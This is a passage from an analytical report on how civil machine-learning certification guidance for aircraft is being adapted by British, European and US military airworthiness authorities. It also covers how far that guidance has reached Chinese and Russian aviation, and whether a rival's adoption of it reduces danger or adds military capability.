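The MAA also wants performance targets that fit the operating context, with more confidence required where failure would be more dangerous. But it regards testing under every foreseeable condition as infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Its position is closer to the industry committee's than to that of the FAA, which thinks the committee's draft relies too much on process. The MAA says operators should keep looking for evidence that contradicts the safety case after approval.

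Under the notice, the amount of scrutiny for smaller drones that do not need full certification depends on their technical characteristics, their intended use and the danger to other people, including the public. For learning systems that adapt in service, the MAA mentions manual overrides, "kill switches" and limits on operations as possible ways to make up for missing assurance. Air traffic equipment has its own review item, which works much like the MCRI.

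The MAA notice has two gaps that also appear in the civil texts. It does not discuss decoys, poisoned training data or an enemy who studies the model, although the MAA's existing frameworks include civil security standards. Its scope is also defined by flight safety, so a target recogniser that only informs an operator would probably fall outside it. The MAA does not need EASA's ethics assessment because the notice applies the Ministry of Defence's own five ethical principles.

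### What the European Defence Agency took from EASA

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) covers land, sea and air systems. Its working group describes it as "food for thought" for defence ministries and industry, and it is not a set of rules. Its development process, including the W-shaped sequence and the idea of a constituent, comes directly from Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper and the draft of ED-324/ARP6983.

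The working group extends the sequence to symbolic AI, where engineers manage and verify a knowledge base instead of training data. The white paper also calls EASA's objectives a good starting point for AI on embedded computers and recommends refining them and combining them with DO-178C.

The working group thinks the civil process fits defence least well when conditions change quickly. In its example, an enemy covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation during the night, and a detector on a fighter no longer recognises them. The air force has to retrain the detector before the next day's mission, which may leave no time to repeat the whole development cycle. The working group wants certification authorities to help define how to weigh the safety of the system and its users against the importance of the mission.

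Such a trade has a precedent. Pittini and Kourousis note that military operators can accept more airworthiness risk in wartime, for instance by postponing maintenance, whereas a civil operator never knowingly flies an aircraft that is not airworthy. An engineer who postpones an inspection usually knows which part has gone unchecked, but it is much harder to tell what risk a commander accepts by using a hastily retrained model. Scarce data also limits what a test can show. If a reconnaissance flight brought back 60 independent images of the camouflaged batteries, and developers used 30 for training and 30 for testing, a perfect test result would show only that the detector misses fewer than about 10 per cent of such batteries.

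More broadly, the working group proposes relying less on evidence from development and more on run-time assurance, such as monitors and backup systems. This is sensible for behaviour that a monitor can recognise as unsafe, such as a dive towards the ground. It helps less with the camouflaged batteries, because a monitor would need another way to find them to tell that the detector had missed one.

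The white paper is inconsistent about deception. Its main argument for rapid updates is the camouflage example, but a later passage calls tricks such as painting tanks pink "a very remote concern" while AI still struggles with basic tasks. The section on complying with both civil and military rules consists of five short notes, two of them questions. The annex adds a proposal that defence authorities agree new rules on top of the civil framework and that manufacturers demonstrate mission performance separately, through qualification. It leaves the content of those rules to later work, including EICACS, an EU-funded project on collaborative air combat.

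The white paper's list of 45 properties of trustworthy military AI includes sovereignty, a state's ability to develop and use a system without depending on others. This addition has no counterpart among the four parts of EASA's framework. The working group wants ministries to measure the risk of relying on common machine learning software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. It would not ban a foreign tool outright if an independent monitor could detect unintended behaviour.

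Ten of the 16 named authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA. They include Kaakai, one of the chairs of EUROCAE's working group, and a co-author of the Airbus case studies. The white paper is good evidence that European defence companies want to build on the civil process, but it provides little independent evidence that the process works for weapons.

### The European criteria and the French recommendation

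A military certification team in Europe is more likely to start from the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (EMACC, 2018). The handbook sets out general criteria and links them to existing civil and military standards. An authority uses these to build the requirements for a particular aircraft. Edition 3.1 dates from September 2018, more than a year before EASA's first AI roadmap, so it could not have covered learning assurance.

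The structure of EMACC comes from the United States. For edition 3.0, the EDA revised every criterion to match MIL-HDBK-516C, the American military handbook. A European authority that wants to certify a neural network under EMACC therefore probably faces the same difficulties with the software criteria as the US Air Force. De Cacqueray and colleagues, in the paper with the Airbus case studies, warn that EASA's specifications may not be enough when an authority uses EMACC. They expect that future military standards may have to cover mission criticality, robustness in combat and ethics.

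French industry has worked on its own recommendation, which *Trusting Machine-Learning Applications in Aeronautics* (2023) summarises. Experts from Dassault, Thales, Safran and the aerospace laboratory ONERA were then drafting it for BNAE, the French aerospace standards office. Airbus, the missile maker MBDA and the Paris airports operator ADP also took part. For each development activity, the draft identifies risks and proposes ways to reduce them. In data labelling, for example, one risk would be that two people label the same image differently, and one remedy would be to measure how often they disagree.

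The French draft lists risks and remedies, which shows why each activity is included, whereas EASA's objectives set out what an applicant has to achieve. This could make the draft easier to adapt, because an engineer who drops a remedy can see which risk is left uncovered. The draft also mentions reinforcement learning, the usual method for air combat agents, which Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper left out.

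However, this is an industry recommendation, and its authors' employers would have to comply with any rule based on it. France's defence procurement agency, the DGA, is responsible for the initial certification of military aircraft, so a BNAE text would affect a certification only if the DGA accepted it, either in general or for a particular project.

### The US position

The American system also tailors its criteria to each aircraft. MIL-HDBK-516, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, covers all crewed and uncrewed military aircraft but is "for guidance only". The US Air Force's *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process* calls for each aircraft to have a certification basis, which is a tailored version of the handbook with criteria, standards and methods of compliance. Once the authority approves this version, the design is judged against it. An older Air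 Force bulletin explains that the certification basis can include exemptions.

The US Air Force's public advice on machine learning is a two-page advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022). The advisory says that machine learning designs typically do not meet all the expectations for software in Section 15 of the handbook, because established testing and analysis may not verify them well enough. Programme offices may therefore need to design a special architecture and tailor the standards and methods of compliance. The advisory urges them to consult the Air Force's airworthiness specialists early.

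The advisory does not say which criteria to change or what evidence could replace them. It also groups neural networks with "non-deterministic algorithms" and describes them as adaptive, although a frozen network is deterministic and does not adapt. The MAA separates fixed models from adaptive ones and can therefore give more useful advice on where to start.

The Air Force cites no civil text on machine learning, although the industry committee's statement of concerns and Issue 1 of EASA's concept paper were both available by then. Its recommendations resemble the British ones. Both call for protecting the aircraft through its architecture and settling the evidence for each project with the authority, a position the Air Force apparently reached without the civil guidance. EASA and the committee can add detail that the advisory lacks, such as what to record about training data and how to test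 a model after installation.

In *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, lesliehenry1 of the consultancy Dayton Aerospace reports that a new version of the handbook came out on 29 May 2026, after three years of work. The new version separates the checks an aircraft needs before flight testing from those it needs before operations. This could suit learned components, since flight tests can supply data for the later checks. The announcement does not mention machine learning.

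The 2022 advisory applies to all versions of the handbook, so the new version does not automatically cancel it. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* lists the advisory among current documents, but the newest of these dates from June 2025, so the advisory's status under the new handbook is uncertain.

The civil guidance could still apply to some American military aircraft through the FAA. Pittini and Kourousis describe an FAA office that certifies military versions of commercial aircraft under an agreement with the Department of Defense. If the FAA recognises ARP6983, a manufacturer could use it for a machine learning component on a tanker or patrol aircraft derived from an airliner. Certification of a purpose-built fighter would still depend on the military handbook.

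### How strong this evidence is

None of the three main texts, from the MAA, the EDA and the US Air Force, describes a learned component that an authority has approved using the civil machine learning guidance. They show that military specialists find the guidance useful for planning, which demands much less of it than deciding whether an aircraft may fly. A published MCRI for a real component, with the objectives that the MAA kept, changed and dropped, would be far more informative, but applicants and authorities usually keep such documents private.

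The British case shows that an authority can use EASA's guidance without belonging to EASA, which the UK left at the end of 2020. But the MAA had already modelled its certification process on EASA's, and British engineers had worked under European rules for years. Issue 2 is easier to read for people who already know what an authority expects in a certification plan.

Simmons reports that eight countries outside the EU were also adopting the EMARs or aligning with them by October 2025: Australia, Canada, Colombia, Japan, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Australia spent 2015 and 2016 preparing for the change and completed it in 2018. Simmons warns that such projects are hard. He founded a consultancy that advises on them, so he has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, but his warning is plausible because publishing rules does not give an authority's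 staff the skill to apply them.

These countries can also get help from manufacturers and allied authorities. Manufacturers such as Airbus and Thales work with both civil and military authorities and have staff on the committee writing the standard. Allied authorities can compare decisions or formally recognise each other's approvals. When F-16s went to Ukraine and Romania in 2025, three national authorities used the shared requirements to coordinate the paperwork. The Dutch defence minister said this had greatly reduced the administrative burden.

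The civil guidance is harder to apply in Ukraine. The country has adopted the main EMARs, but slides from the European Defence Agency (2025) conference on military airworthiness describe two parallel systems, because its aircraft fall into two groups according to who oversees their design and production. The groups are probably Western aircraft and Soviet types whose designers no longer cooperate. EASA's rules rely on a design organisation to answer the authority's questions and correct faults throughout an aircraft's life. Learning assurance relies on this even more, because without the developer's training data and records, an authority can assess little except the model's behaviour.

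## How far the guidance has reached Chinese and Russian aviation

Allied military authorities have named the civil texts they work from. For China, the evidence is mainly research papers and civil policy, and for Russia there is very little evidence of any kind. Neither the Chinese papers nor the civil policy shows that the Chinese air force uses the guidance to certify aircraft, and a citation in a Chinese journal does not show that even civil regulators use it.

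| Stage | What would establish it | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A way to obtain the text | Established for EASA's papers; possible for drafts of the standard through EUROCAE membership | Established for EASA's papers |
| Citation in research | A paper that names the text | Established | Not established |
| Adoption in civil rules | A regulation or accepted means of compliance based on the text | Not established; standards planned | Not established for machine learning |
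| Use in military approval | A military requirement or certification record that cites the text | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" means only that evidence is missing. An authority could have reached that stage without publishing anything about it.

It is unclear whether any Chinese organisation is helping to draft the standard. One CETC company is a full member of EUROCAE and so could join WG-114, but the membership list does not show whether it has. Chinese participation in SAE's G-34 is equally uncertain.

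### What a Chinese certification laboratory has taken from the texts

The Chinese papers that engage most closely with the civil guidance come from the Civil Aviation University of China (CAUC) in Tianjin, which has a key laboratory for civil aircraft airworthiness. In *Research progress of AI-based avionics system certification for airworthiness compliance* (2023), Dong, Liu and four colleagues, all from that laboratory, examine how a manufacturer could show that avionics containing AI are safe. Their funding came from China's national key research programme, a civil aviation fund of the National Natural Science Foundation, a university research fund and a scheme for graduate students in Tianjin.

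The review takes a good deal from EASA. It presents the W-shaped process from the first CoDANN study as a targeted improvement on ordinary development assurance and describes EASA's seven-part checklist for trustworthy AI. It also matches EASA's autonomy levels to a plan by the Chinese airliner manufacturer COMAC, in which AI would assist the crew until 2025, make single-pilot flight possible between 2025 and 2035, and fly the aircraft by itself between 2035 and 2050. Dong and colleagues also take a development life cycle, published in 2021, from the SAE and EUROCAE committee. They note that it fits fully into the existing aviation standards and does not prescribe a V-shaped or W-shaped process.

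The review's most practical part is a table of 32 points for developers to consider, in six groups that run from safety assessment to maintenance. They include protecting data sets from poisoning, identifying every step that converts the trained model into the installed one, and sending service records back to the manufacturer. The table is a fair summary of the European approach as it stood in 2022, when the review was submitted. But it sets no limits for error rates, sample sizes or differences between the trained and installed models, so an assessor could not use it to decide when to reject a system.

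The review also borrows a definition of Level 3B that quickly went out of date. Under that definition, the pilot cannot intervene in the system's decisions, but EASA has since redefined the level by whether anyone supervises the system.

Dong and colleagues describe one alternative to learning assurance, in which an AI system could earn a licence as a pilot does, after perhaps hundreds of thousands of simulated flight hours and thousands of real ones. The idea comes from a 2015 NASA report and emphasizes performance over development records. However, even 3,000 real hours without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 per hour, the target for a minor failure condition. But seven of the 17 possible AI functions listed in the review could fail catastrophically.

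### Two attempts to put a learned model into a safety assessment

Researchers from the same laboratory and COMAC's design institute in Shanghai have worked on the narrower problem of how to get a neural network's failure probability in a form that engineers can use in an ordinary safety assessment. In *Safety assessment for airborne CNN classifier based on conditional Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2024), Ma, Bai and colleagues study a network that identifies types of interference with satellite navigation signals. The national key research programme paid for the work.

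They train the network to tighten its PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on its true error. They then combine this bound with the hardware's reliability to get a failure figure for the whole component. Their bound is tighter than both an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound and one based on the VC dimension. The paper cites DO-178, DO-254, EASA's two roadmaps and the first CoDANN study, but not EASA's concept papers or ARP6983. Its safety assessment follows the older standard ARP4761.

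This is a serious attempt to fill a gap in the civil guidance. However, engineers can convert a bound on errors per signal into a failure rate per hour only if they know how often the signals occur. Suppose an aircraft meets jamming once in 1,000 flight hours and the bound allows the network to misidentify 5 per cent of jamming signals. The bound then allows 5 × 10⁻⁵ errors per flight hour. If a war brings jamming once an hour, the figure rises to 5 × 10⁻², although the network and the bound have not changed.

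*Safety assessment for airborne intelligent avoidance system based on Bayesian optimization* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, assesses a reinforcement learning agent that steers a drone away from other aircraft. The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 excludes reinforcement learning. The assessment again follows ARP4761. Engineers identify the hazard of a wrong manoeuvre, set safety targets, choose an architecture and assign development assurance levels. They then look for the conditions in which the agent fails.

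Testing every condition would take too many simulations, so the researchers run a few, fit a simple statistical model to the results, and use it to choose which conditions to simulate next. They choose conditions where the result is uncertain, where safe and unsafe cases meet, or where failures are likely. In their example, the reference failure probability is 8.41 × 10⁻⁵. Their estimate differs from it by 0.04 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for random sampling and 4.2 per cent for uniform sampling.

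The method looks efficient in the example, which varies only two inputs, the distance and the angle between the aircraft. With 100 values for each input, there are 10,000 combinations. An air combat agent with ten inputs would have 10²⁰, and a simple statistical model might not find the dangerous ones. The failure probability also depends on how often the researchers assume each distance and angle occurs.

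### The 2025 paper that cites Issue 2 and Draft 6B

The clearest sign that Chinese researchers follow the newest texts is a 2025 paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, a Chinese aerospace journal. *An explainable decision-making method for resource allocation in IMA system* cites both Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper and Draft 6B of ARP6983. Four of the six authors worked at CAUC. The others worked for COMAC's flight test company and for a computing institute in Xi'an that belongs to AVIC, the state group that builds most of China's military aircraft. The paper describes its funding only as a "ministerial-level project" and doesn't name the ministry, so that description does not show whether the money was civil or military.

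The researchers trained an agent to decide where each program runs in integrated modular avionics (IMA), in which many aircraft functions share a few computers instead of each having its own. Their simulated aircraft has ten partitions, or protected shares of computing time and memory, spread over four processing modules. The agent uses small networks with two layers of 64 units and trained for 80,000 steps. It allocated resources better than both a rule that takes the best immediate option and similar reinforcement learning methods.

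To explain the agent's decisions, the researchers first extract its policy from aggregated and resampled training data. They then apply SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose an agent chooses a certain module with probability 0.2 given no information, 0.5 given only the processor load, 0.3 given only the memory use, and 0.8 given both. Processor load raises the probability by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 0.4. The same calculation credits memory use with 0.2, and the two credits add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

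What the paper takes from EASA is specific. A table checks the method against four of Issue 2's objectives on explainability and marks all four as met:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | State why each of them needs an explanation |
| EXP-03 | Choose and record the methods of explanation |
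| EXP-04 | Design the system so that it can report how confident it is in an output |

A research team can meet the first three largely through documentation. The fourth is harder because SHAP shows how much each input moved the decision, but not how likely the decision is to be right. It would need a separate measure of confidence to satisfy EXP-04. The explanations also describe the extracted policy, so they help an investigator only if that policy behaves like the original agent. The researchers assessed their own work, and the four objectives are a small part of what EASA asks for. EASA also left reinforcement learning to a later edition than Issue 2, so meeting these objectives would not have made the agent certifiable under Issue 2.

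It is much less clear whether the researchers used ARP6983, because the compliance table draws only on EASA's text. Their reference to Draft 6B gives a date of 26 June 2023 and an online access date of 24 January 2025. The draft cannot date from June 2023, because the committee was still working on Draft 5B that December. The date may instead belong to a web page about the project. The access date is about six months before EUROCAE opened the draft of ED-324 to non-members, so the researchers could have obtained Draft 6B through a participant, or they could have cited a page that listed its title and version without reading the draft itself.

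### Links between civil certification research and military aviation

Some of the organisations and subjects in these papers overlap with military work. *Research on method of comprehensive electronic system reconstruction for multi-tasking*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also studies how to rearrange software on modular avionics. Their employers include Northwestern Polytechnical University, an aircraft design institute in Xi'an, the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, and what appears to be the same AVIC computing institute. An engineer at that institute could easily learn about EASA's objectives from a colleague on the civil project.

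The 2025 paper on explainable avionics cites a 2020 study of reconfigurable avionics for advanced fighters, whose first author was Zhao Changxiao. A researcher of that name works in CAUC's airworthiness laboratory and led *Integrated avionics system safety optimization method based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024). If this is the same person, one specialist has worked on both fighter avionics and civil certification, which would be unremarkable in any country with a large aircraft industry. Knowledge could pass between the two fields this way, but this does not show that a fighter programme used the civil guidance.

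The review by Dong and colleagues also uses military examples, including DARPA's dogfighting tournament, Boeing's Loyal Wingman drone and a Black Hawk helicopter that flew for 30 minutes without a crew, to illustrate what AI can do on an aircraft. Its compliance table is for civil aircraft, and the researchers do not apply it to any of these military systems.

Chinese military test specialists seem to learn more from American flight tests than from European regulation. *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), a review by researchers at the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University, uses the X-62A as a main example. It proposes a sequence that runs from requirements and the design of test environments, through a modified test aircraft and ground checks, to an evaluation in flight. Its introduction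 mentions one idea from the civil work, the use of ODD models to generate test data for ACAS X.

The review reports that most results remain in the laboratory, that some algorithms perform poorly under electronic interference and in extreme weather, and that models transfer poorly between types of aircraft. EASA's objectives address the same problems of robustness and generalisation, but anyone who tries to fly a learned agent will encounter them, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing from EASA.

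A shared interest in explainability is also weak evidence of a connection to the civil guidance. In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want to explain the decisions of agents that fight alongside crewed aircraft, because people find it hard to interpret and trust what such agents have learned. Military researchers could arrive at that aim without a European regulator. A copied objective number, such as EXP-04, would be much stronger evidence.

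### What China's civil regulator has adopted

China's binding rule on certification is the Ministry of Transport's *民用航空产品和零部件合格审定规定* (2017), which the ministry amended in February 2024. It covers type, production and airworthiness certificates for civil aircraft, engines and propellers, and its definition of parts includes airborne equipment and software. A manufacturer that wanted to put a neural network on a Chinese airliner would therefore need approval from the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) under this rule.

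China has copied the structure of Western civil rules before. In 2017, the FAA and EASA rewrote their requirements for small aeroplanes to set safety objectives and leave the detailed methods to industry standards. Five years later, the Ministry of Transport's *正常类飞机适航规定* (2022) did the same for aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum weight of 8,618 kilograms. The Chinese version follows essentially the same drafting principles as the FAA's, according to *Research on airworthiness technology and standards for low-altitude equipment* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2025). It is therefore plausible that CAAC will eventually adapt Western rules on machine learning too, but one precedent is not enough to predict when or how closely.

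In late 2025 CAAC issued a policy on AI in civil aviation. Seetao's *Opinions on the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence and Civil Aviation* (2025) dates it to 19 November, while SESEC's *China Issued Opinions on Promoting “AI+ Civil Aviation*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives 5 December. The policy aims for China to be using AI in safety, operations, passenger travel, logistics, regulation and construction by 2027. By 2030 it aims for wider use and better arrangements for governing AI and keeping it safe.

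Most of the policy concerns services and data. It lists 42 applications, such as intelligent loading and warehousing, and calls for standards on how the industry collects, labels and checks data. It also calls for a wider system of AI standards, including testing and certification, and for trials of those standards. SESEC reports no objectives for a learned component on board an aircraft and no reference to EASA's guidance. The policy shows that CAAC intends to write standards, but their content remains open.

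China's recent contribution to international work on AI has a similar emphasis. In May 2026 China presented ICAO's *Application Research and Exploration of Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Information* (2026) to a regional meeting in Bangkok. The paper describes ground-based language models that summarise pre-flight bulletins, answer questions about aeronautical publications and help staff issue notices to pilots.

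CAAC, like other authorities, writes special conditions for new types of aircraft one project at a time. Ding and colleagues, at CAUC and Beihang University, criticise this practice as inefficient and not rigorous enough. They propose a new set of standards for drones and electric aircraft, with separate requirements for structures, control systems and AI. They summarise the EASA and FAA roadmaps in some detail but do not write the AI requirements. They propose testing AI in a "digital proving ground", a large simulation of aircraft, airspace and traffic. The quality of the test evidence would depend on how closely the simulation matched real flying.

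In its September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific directors general, EASA asked the conference to note the roadmap, the first rule proposal and the draft of Issue 3, and to encourage further exchanges. It did not ask any state to adopt these documents. An authority could usefully put EASA's suggested questions to its own applicants without adopting EASA's objectives as law.

### Military approval in China and Russia

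CAAC's certification rule covers only civil products, so it does not show how China approves combat aircraft. The Chinese armed forces have their own national standards, the GJB series. A GJB standard that contained learning assurance objectives, or a certification plan that cited Issue 2, would be direct evidence of military use. None of the Chinese works discussed above cites such a document. But most of them concern civil aircraft or research methods, and certification records for individual aircraft are usually private even in allied countries, so the lack of citations is weak evidence that no such document exists.

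The same employers work on civil and military aircraft, but this does not show that they use the civil guidance on both. AVIC's computing institute could use EASA's objectives on a civil project and different rules on a fighter, just as Airbus deals with both EASA and military authorities. The unnamed ministry's funding of the 2025 paper does not show military use either, because a ministry can fund research that no authority ever uses.

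There is even less evidence about Russia. Russia has a counterpart to DO-178C, called KT-178C, which gives its engineers a similar starting point for conventional software. This shows that Russia has adapted a Western aviation standard before, but it does not show what Russia has done about learned components. The State Research Institute of Aviation Systems (GosNIIAS) works on both civil and military avionics and would be an obvious recipient of guidance on machine learning. None of the works discussed above examines what GosNIIAS or a Russian authority has done with that guidance.

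The Chinese Flight Test Establishment's review briefly covers Russian practice. Russia converted Tu-154 airliners into flying laboratories for automatic landing and flight control systems. The aircraft flew in temperatures as low as −50°C, and the reviewers say that Russia did not integrate AI deeply into them. They present this as an alternative approach in which engineers first show that equipment can survive a harsh environment and add intelligent functions later. The account is second-hand, concerns an old platform, and does not explain how Russia would approve a learned component today.

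### What a reader of the texts still lacks

An air force that had all the civil documents would still have most of the work to do. The guidance calls for complete and representative data but does not supply any. CAAC's plans for shared data sets concentrate on passenger travel, flight operations, cargo and airspace. These data sets might help a civil developer predict delays, but they contain little that would help train a fighter's software to recognise a camouflaged missile launcher. A large store of recordings from one aircraft would not solve the problem either, because the Chinese test specialists complained of poor transfer between aircraft types.

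Developers may also need to qualify their tools, which means showing that a program is dependable enough for people to use its output without checking all of it. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the rigour of the qualification should match the risk. Checking a million machine-labelled images at five seconds each would take one person nearly 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks.

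In their review, Dong and colleagues recommend considering qualification for tools that label data automatically or create synthetic examples. They also list Chinese software for explaining models and testing their robustness, built on the MindSpore and PaddlePaddle machine learning frameworks. An air force that wanted to avoid American tools could start with this software, but it is general-purpose, and Dong and colleagues do not report that any aviation authority has qualified it.

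Trained reviewers are harder to obtain than software. China set out to fix four weaknesses in certification capacity, airspace, service quality and emergency response in its 2016 policy on reforming civil aviation, *关于进一步深化民航改革工作的意见* (gov.cn). CAAC has since gained experience with unusual designs, including the EHang EH216-S, an electric aircraft that carries passengers without a pilot. The 2016 policy is therefore a poor guide to CAAC's ability today, and it provides no evidence about military reviewers.

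The 2025 paper on avionics has a column that marks all four objectives as met. In a certification project, that column would be the applicant's claim, and a reviewer would have to check it. The reviewer would ask how the researchers had measured confidence, and whether decisions that the agent reported with 90 per cent confidence were right about 90 per cent of the time. Issue 2 gives the reviewer grounds to ask, but recognising a poor answer takes knowledge of both avionics and statistics. EASA advises authorities to form a group that covers safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. A small air force might struggle to find one qualified person for each field.

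Some of this knowledge comes only from real projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency had worked on several AI certification projects. One involved a system for detecting other aircraft, and EASA might certify that system early in 2026. The published objectives do not show how applicants met them in those projects, which arguments EASA rejected, or what changed its mind.

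Finally, someone must be able to refuse approval. EASA suggests that authorities work out what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, what they can review themselves, and what requires an independent assessment. This is useful only if a developer who withholds the evidence does not get a certificate. In civil aviation, a manufacturer that wants to export an airliner also has to satisfy foreign authorities, which gives it a reason to keep good records even if its own regulator is lenient. A combat aircraft for domestic use has no outside check of this kind. If the officers who need the aircraft by a certain date can overrule its reviewers, the developers can complete every step of the W-shaped process and still field a network that failed its tests.

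## Whether a rival's use of the guidance reduces danger or adds capability

An air force that fields a neural network that has failed its tests endangers others as well as its own crews. Its drone may hit an airliner, stray over a border or fire on an aircraft it has misidentified. Rivals therefore have some interest in each other's testing. But assurance also makes weapons work better, and rivals have an interest in each other's weapons working badly.

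In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a 2019 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie and Kania wrote that cooperation on AI safety can make accidents and miscalculation less likely but may also help a competitor deploy reliable military systems sooner. They left open how much different countries care about reliability when fielding weapons, which largely determines whether a rival's use of the guidance reduces danger or adds capability.

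### Why a safer rival can be good for its opponents

The forces of rival states regularly meet in disputed areas such as the South China Sea. Horowitz and Scharre, in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), warn that an autonomous system there may follow its programming and still do something its commanders did not intend. If it fires, the other side has to guess whether a government ordered the shot. Nobody can call the system back after a ceasefire if it has lost its radio link.

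Parts of the civil guidance address these dangers directly. A drone that detects it has left its operational design domain (ODD) can break off and return to base. EASA also asks developers to specify what data a learned constituent must record, so a government could find out what the network had detected before the drone fired. An opponent might not believe the government's explanation, but without a recording the government would have little evidence on which to base one.

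Competition strengthens the argument that a rival's use of the guidance reduces danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a related result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which mathematically models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In the model, if the two are very hostile and the state that is behind is fairly close, it will skimp on safety to win, and the danger to both falls if it catches up. An air force in that position may field learned components whatever its opponents do. Free guidance makes it easier to do so carefully, though it does not remove the pressure to hurry.

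The argument that a rival's use of the guidance reduces danger is weaker for mistaken attacks than for collisions. The civil scale rates target recognition as having no safety effect, so a rival that followed the guidance exactly could leave its target recogniser almost unchecked. Its opponents would get the full benefit only if the rival added a scale for mission harm, and the allied authorities have not yet published such a scale themselves.

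### Why assurance is also a military advantage

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which also let a driver go faster. It discusses the precedent of the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union but did not share it with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

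The same could happen with drones. Suppose a rival's drones have one dangerous encounter per 1,000 flight hours, and assurance work reduces this to one per 5,000. At 10,000 hours a year, the number of encounters falls from ten to two. But if commanders trust the drones more and fly them for 50,000 hours, the number returns to ten, and the rival has five times as many drone patrols. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect risk compensation. Rivals that have held back from the riskiest technologies can decide to deploy them once they are safer, which reduces or even reverses the safety gain. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about related models, adds that competition often makes the effect stronger.

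It is less clear that the guidance would help a rival field learned systems sooner. Imbrie and Kania note that the difficulty of testing may slow military adoption, so a ready-made process could remove a delay. But Werner and colleagues point out that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, so they had to devise their own for the early steps. Meeting the objectives also takes time, which would delay a reckless air force that adopted them. An air force that refuses to fly anything it cannot trust would still field its systems sooner with the guidance than without it.

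The answer therefore depends on how cautious the rival air force is. Chinese test specialists report that most of their results on air combat remain in the laboratory. This is consistent with caution, but immature technology would explain it equally well.

### Sorting the guidance

The permissive action link was an easy case because it only prevented use. Some parts of the civil guidance resemble it, and others mainly make a neural network work better. The table sorts these parts by their main effect, with a camera system that detects other aircraft as the example.

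| Part of the guidance | Main effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on operating conditions | Restraint | The drone may rely on the detector only in daylight and clear air |
| Monitoring of inputs and performance | Restraint | A backup takes over when the images look unfamiliar |
| Human oversight | Restraint | An operator can cancel a manoeuvre |
| Data recording | Both | Investigators can reconstruct a near miss; developers get new training images |
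| Estimates of error on new data | Both | A bad figure keeps the drone on the ground; a good one encourages wider use |
| Data quality and coverage | Capability | The detector finds aircraft at dusk and against cloud |
| Robustness testing | Capability | It still works in haze or with a dirty lens |
| Information security | Capability | Opponents find it harder to fool |
| Tests of the installed model | Capability | It runs correctly and fast enough on the drone's computer |

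The measures in the capability rows also prevent accidents, because a detector that works in haze will overlook fewer airliners. Better data reduces danger by making the drone better at its job, while a limit or a monitor does so by stopping it from doing something. An opponent would probably least want a rival to follow the security guidance, because that would make the opponent's decoys less effective.

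The two groups are hard to separate in practice because the ODD belongs to both. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give examples of conditions that an ODD can set, such as a permitted altitude range, a geofence, or operation only between 10 am and 2 pm. These conditions restrain the system, but EASA's *Concept Paper* also makes the ODD the basis for collecting data. An air force limited to daytime flight can therefore remove that restraint by extending the ODD to cover night, using the new version as a list of the images to collect, and retraining the model.

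Limits have an advantage over data coverage because outsiders can partly check them. Horowitz and Scharre observe that a state cannot inspect the code of a foreign drone but can watch what the drone does. They suggest that states could agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. If a rival promised that its drones would stay east of a line or above a certain height, its opponents could check with radar, but they could not check a promise that 20 per cent of the training images show fog.

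### One detector with two uses

The same work can both reduce danger and add capability, as the aircraft detector shows. Suppose a rival's patrol drone meets 500 civil aircraft at dusk each year and its network misses 10 per cent of them because few of its training images show dusk. If the rival forbids flights that rely on the detector at dusk, it avoids all 50 misses but loses its dusk patrols. If it instead follows the guidance on data coverage, finds the gap and reduces the miss rate to 2 per cent, the drone misses ten aircraft a year and the patrols continue. In a war, the improved drone would also find 98 of every 100 opposing aircraft at dusk instead of 90.

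Better identification also both reduces danger and adds capability. If there are 200 airliners and ten fighters in an area, a network that mistakes 2 per cent of airliners for fighters will misidentify about four airliners. Reducing that rate to 0.2 per cent makes an attack on an airliner much less likely, and it also means the rival sends fewer interceptors after the wrong aircraft.

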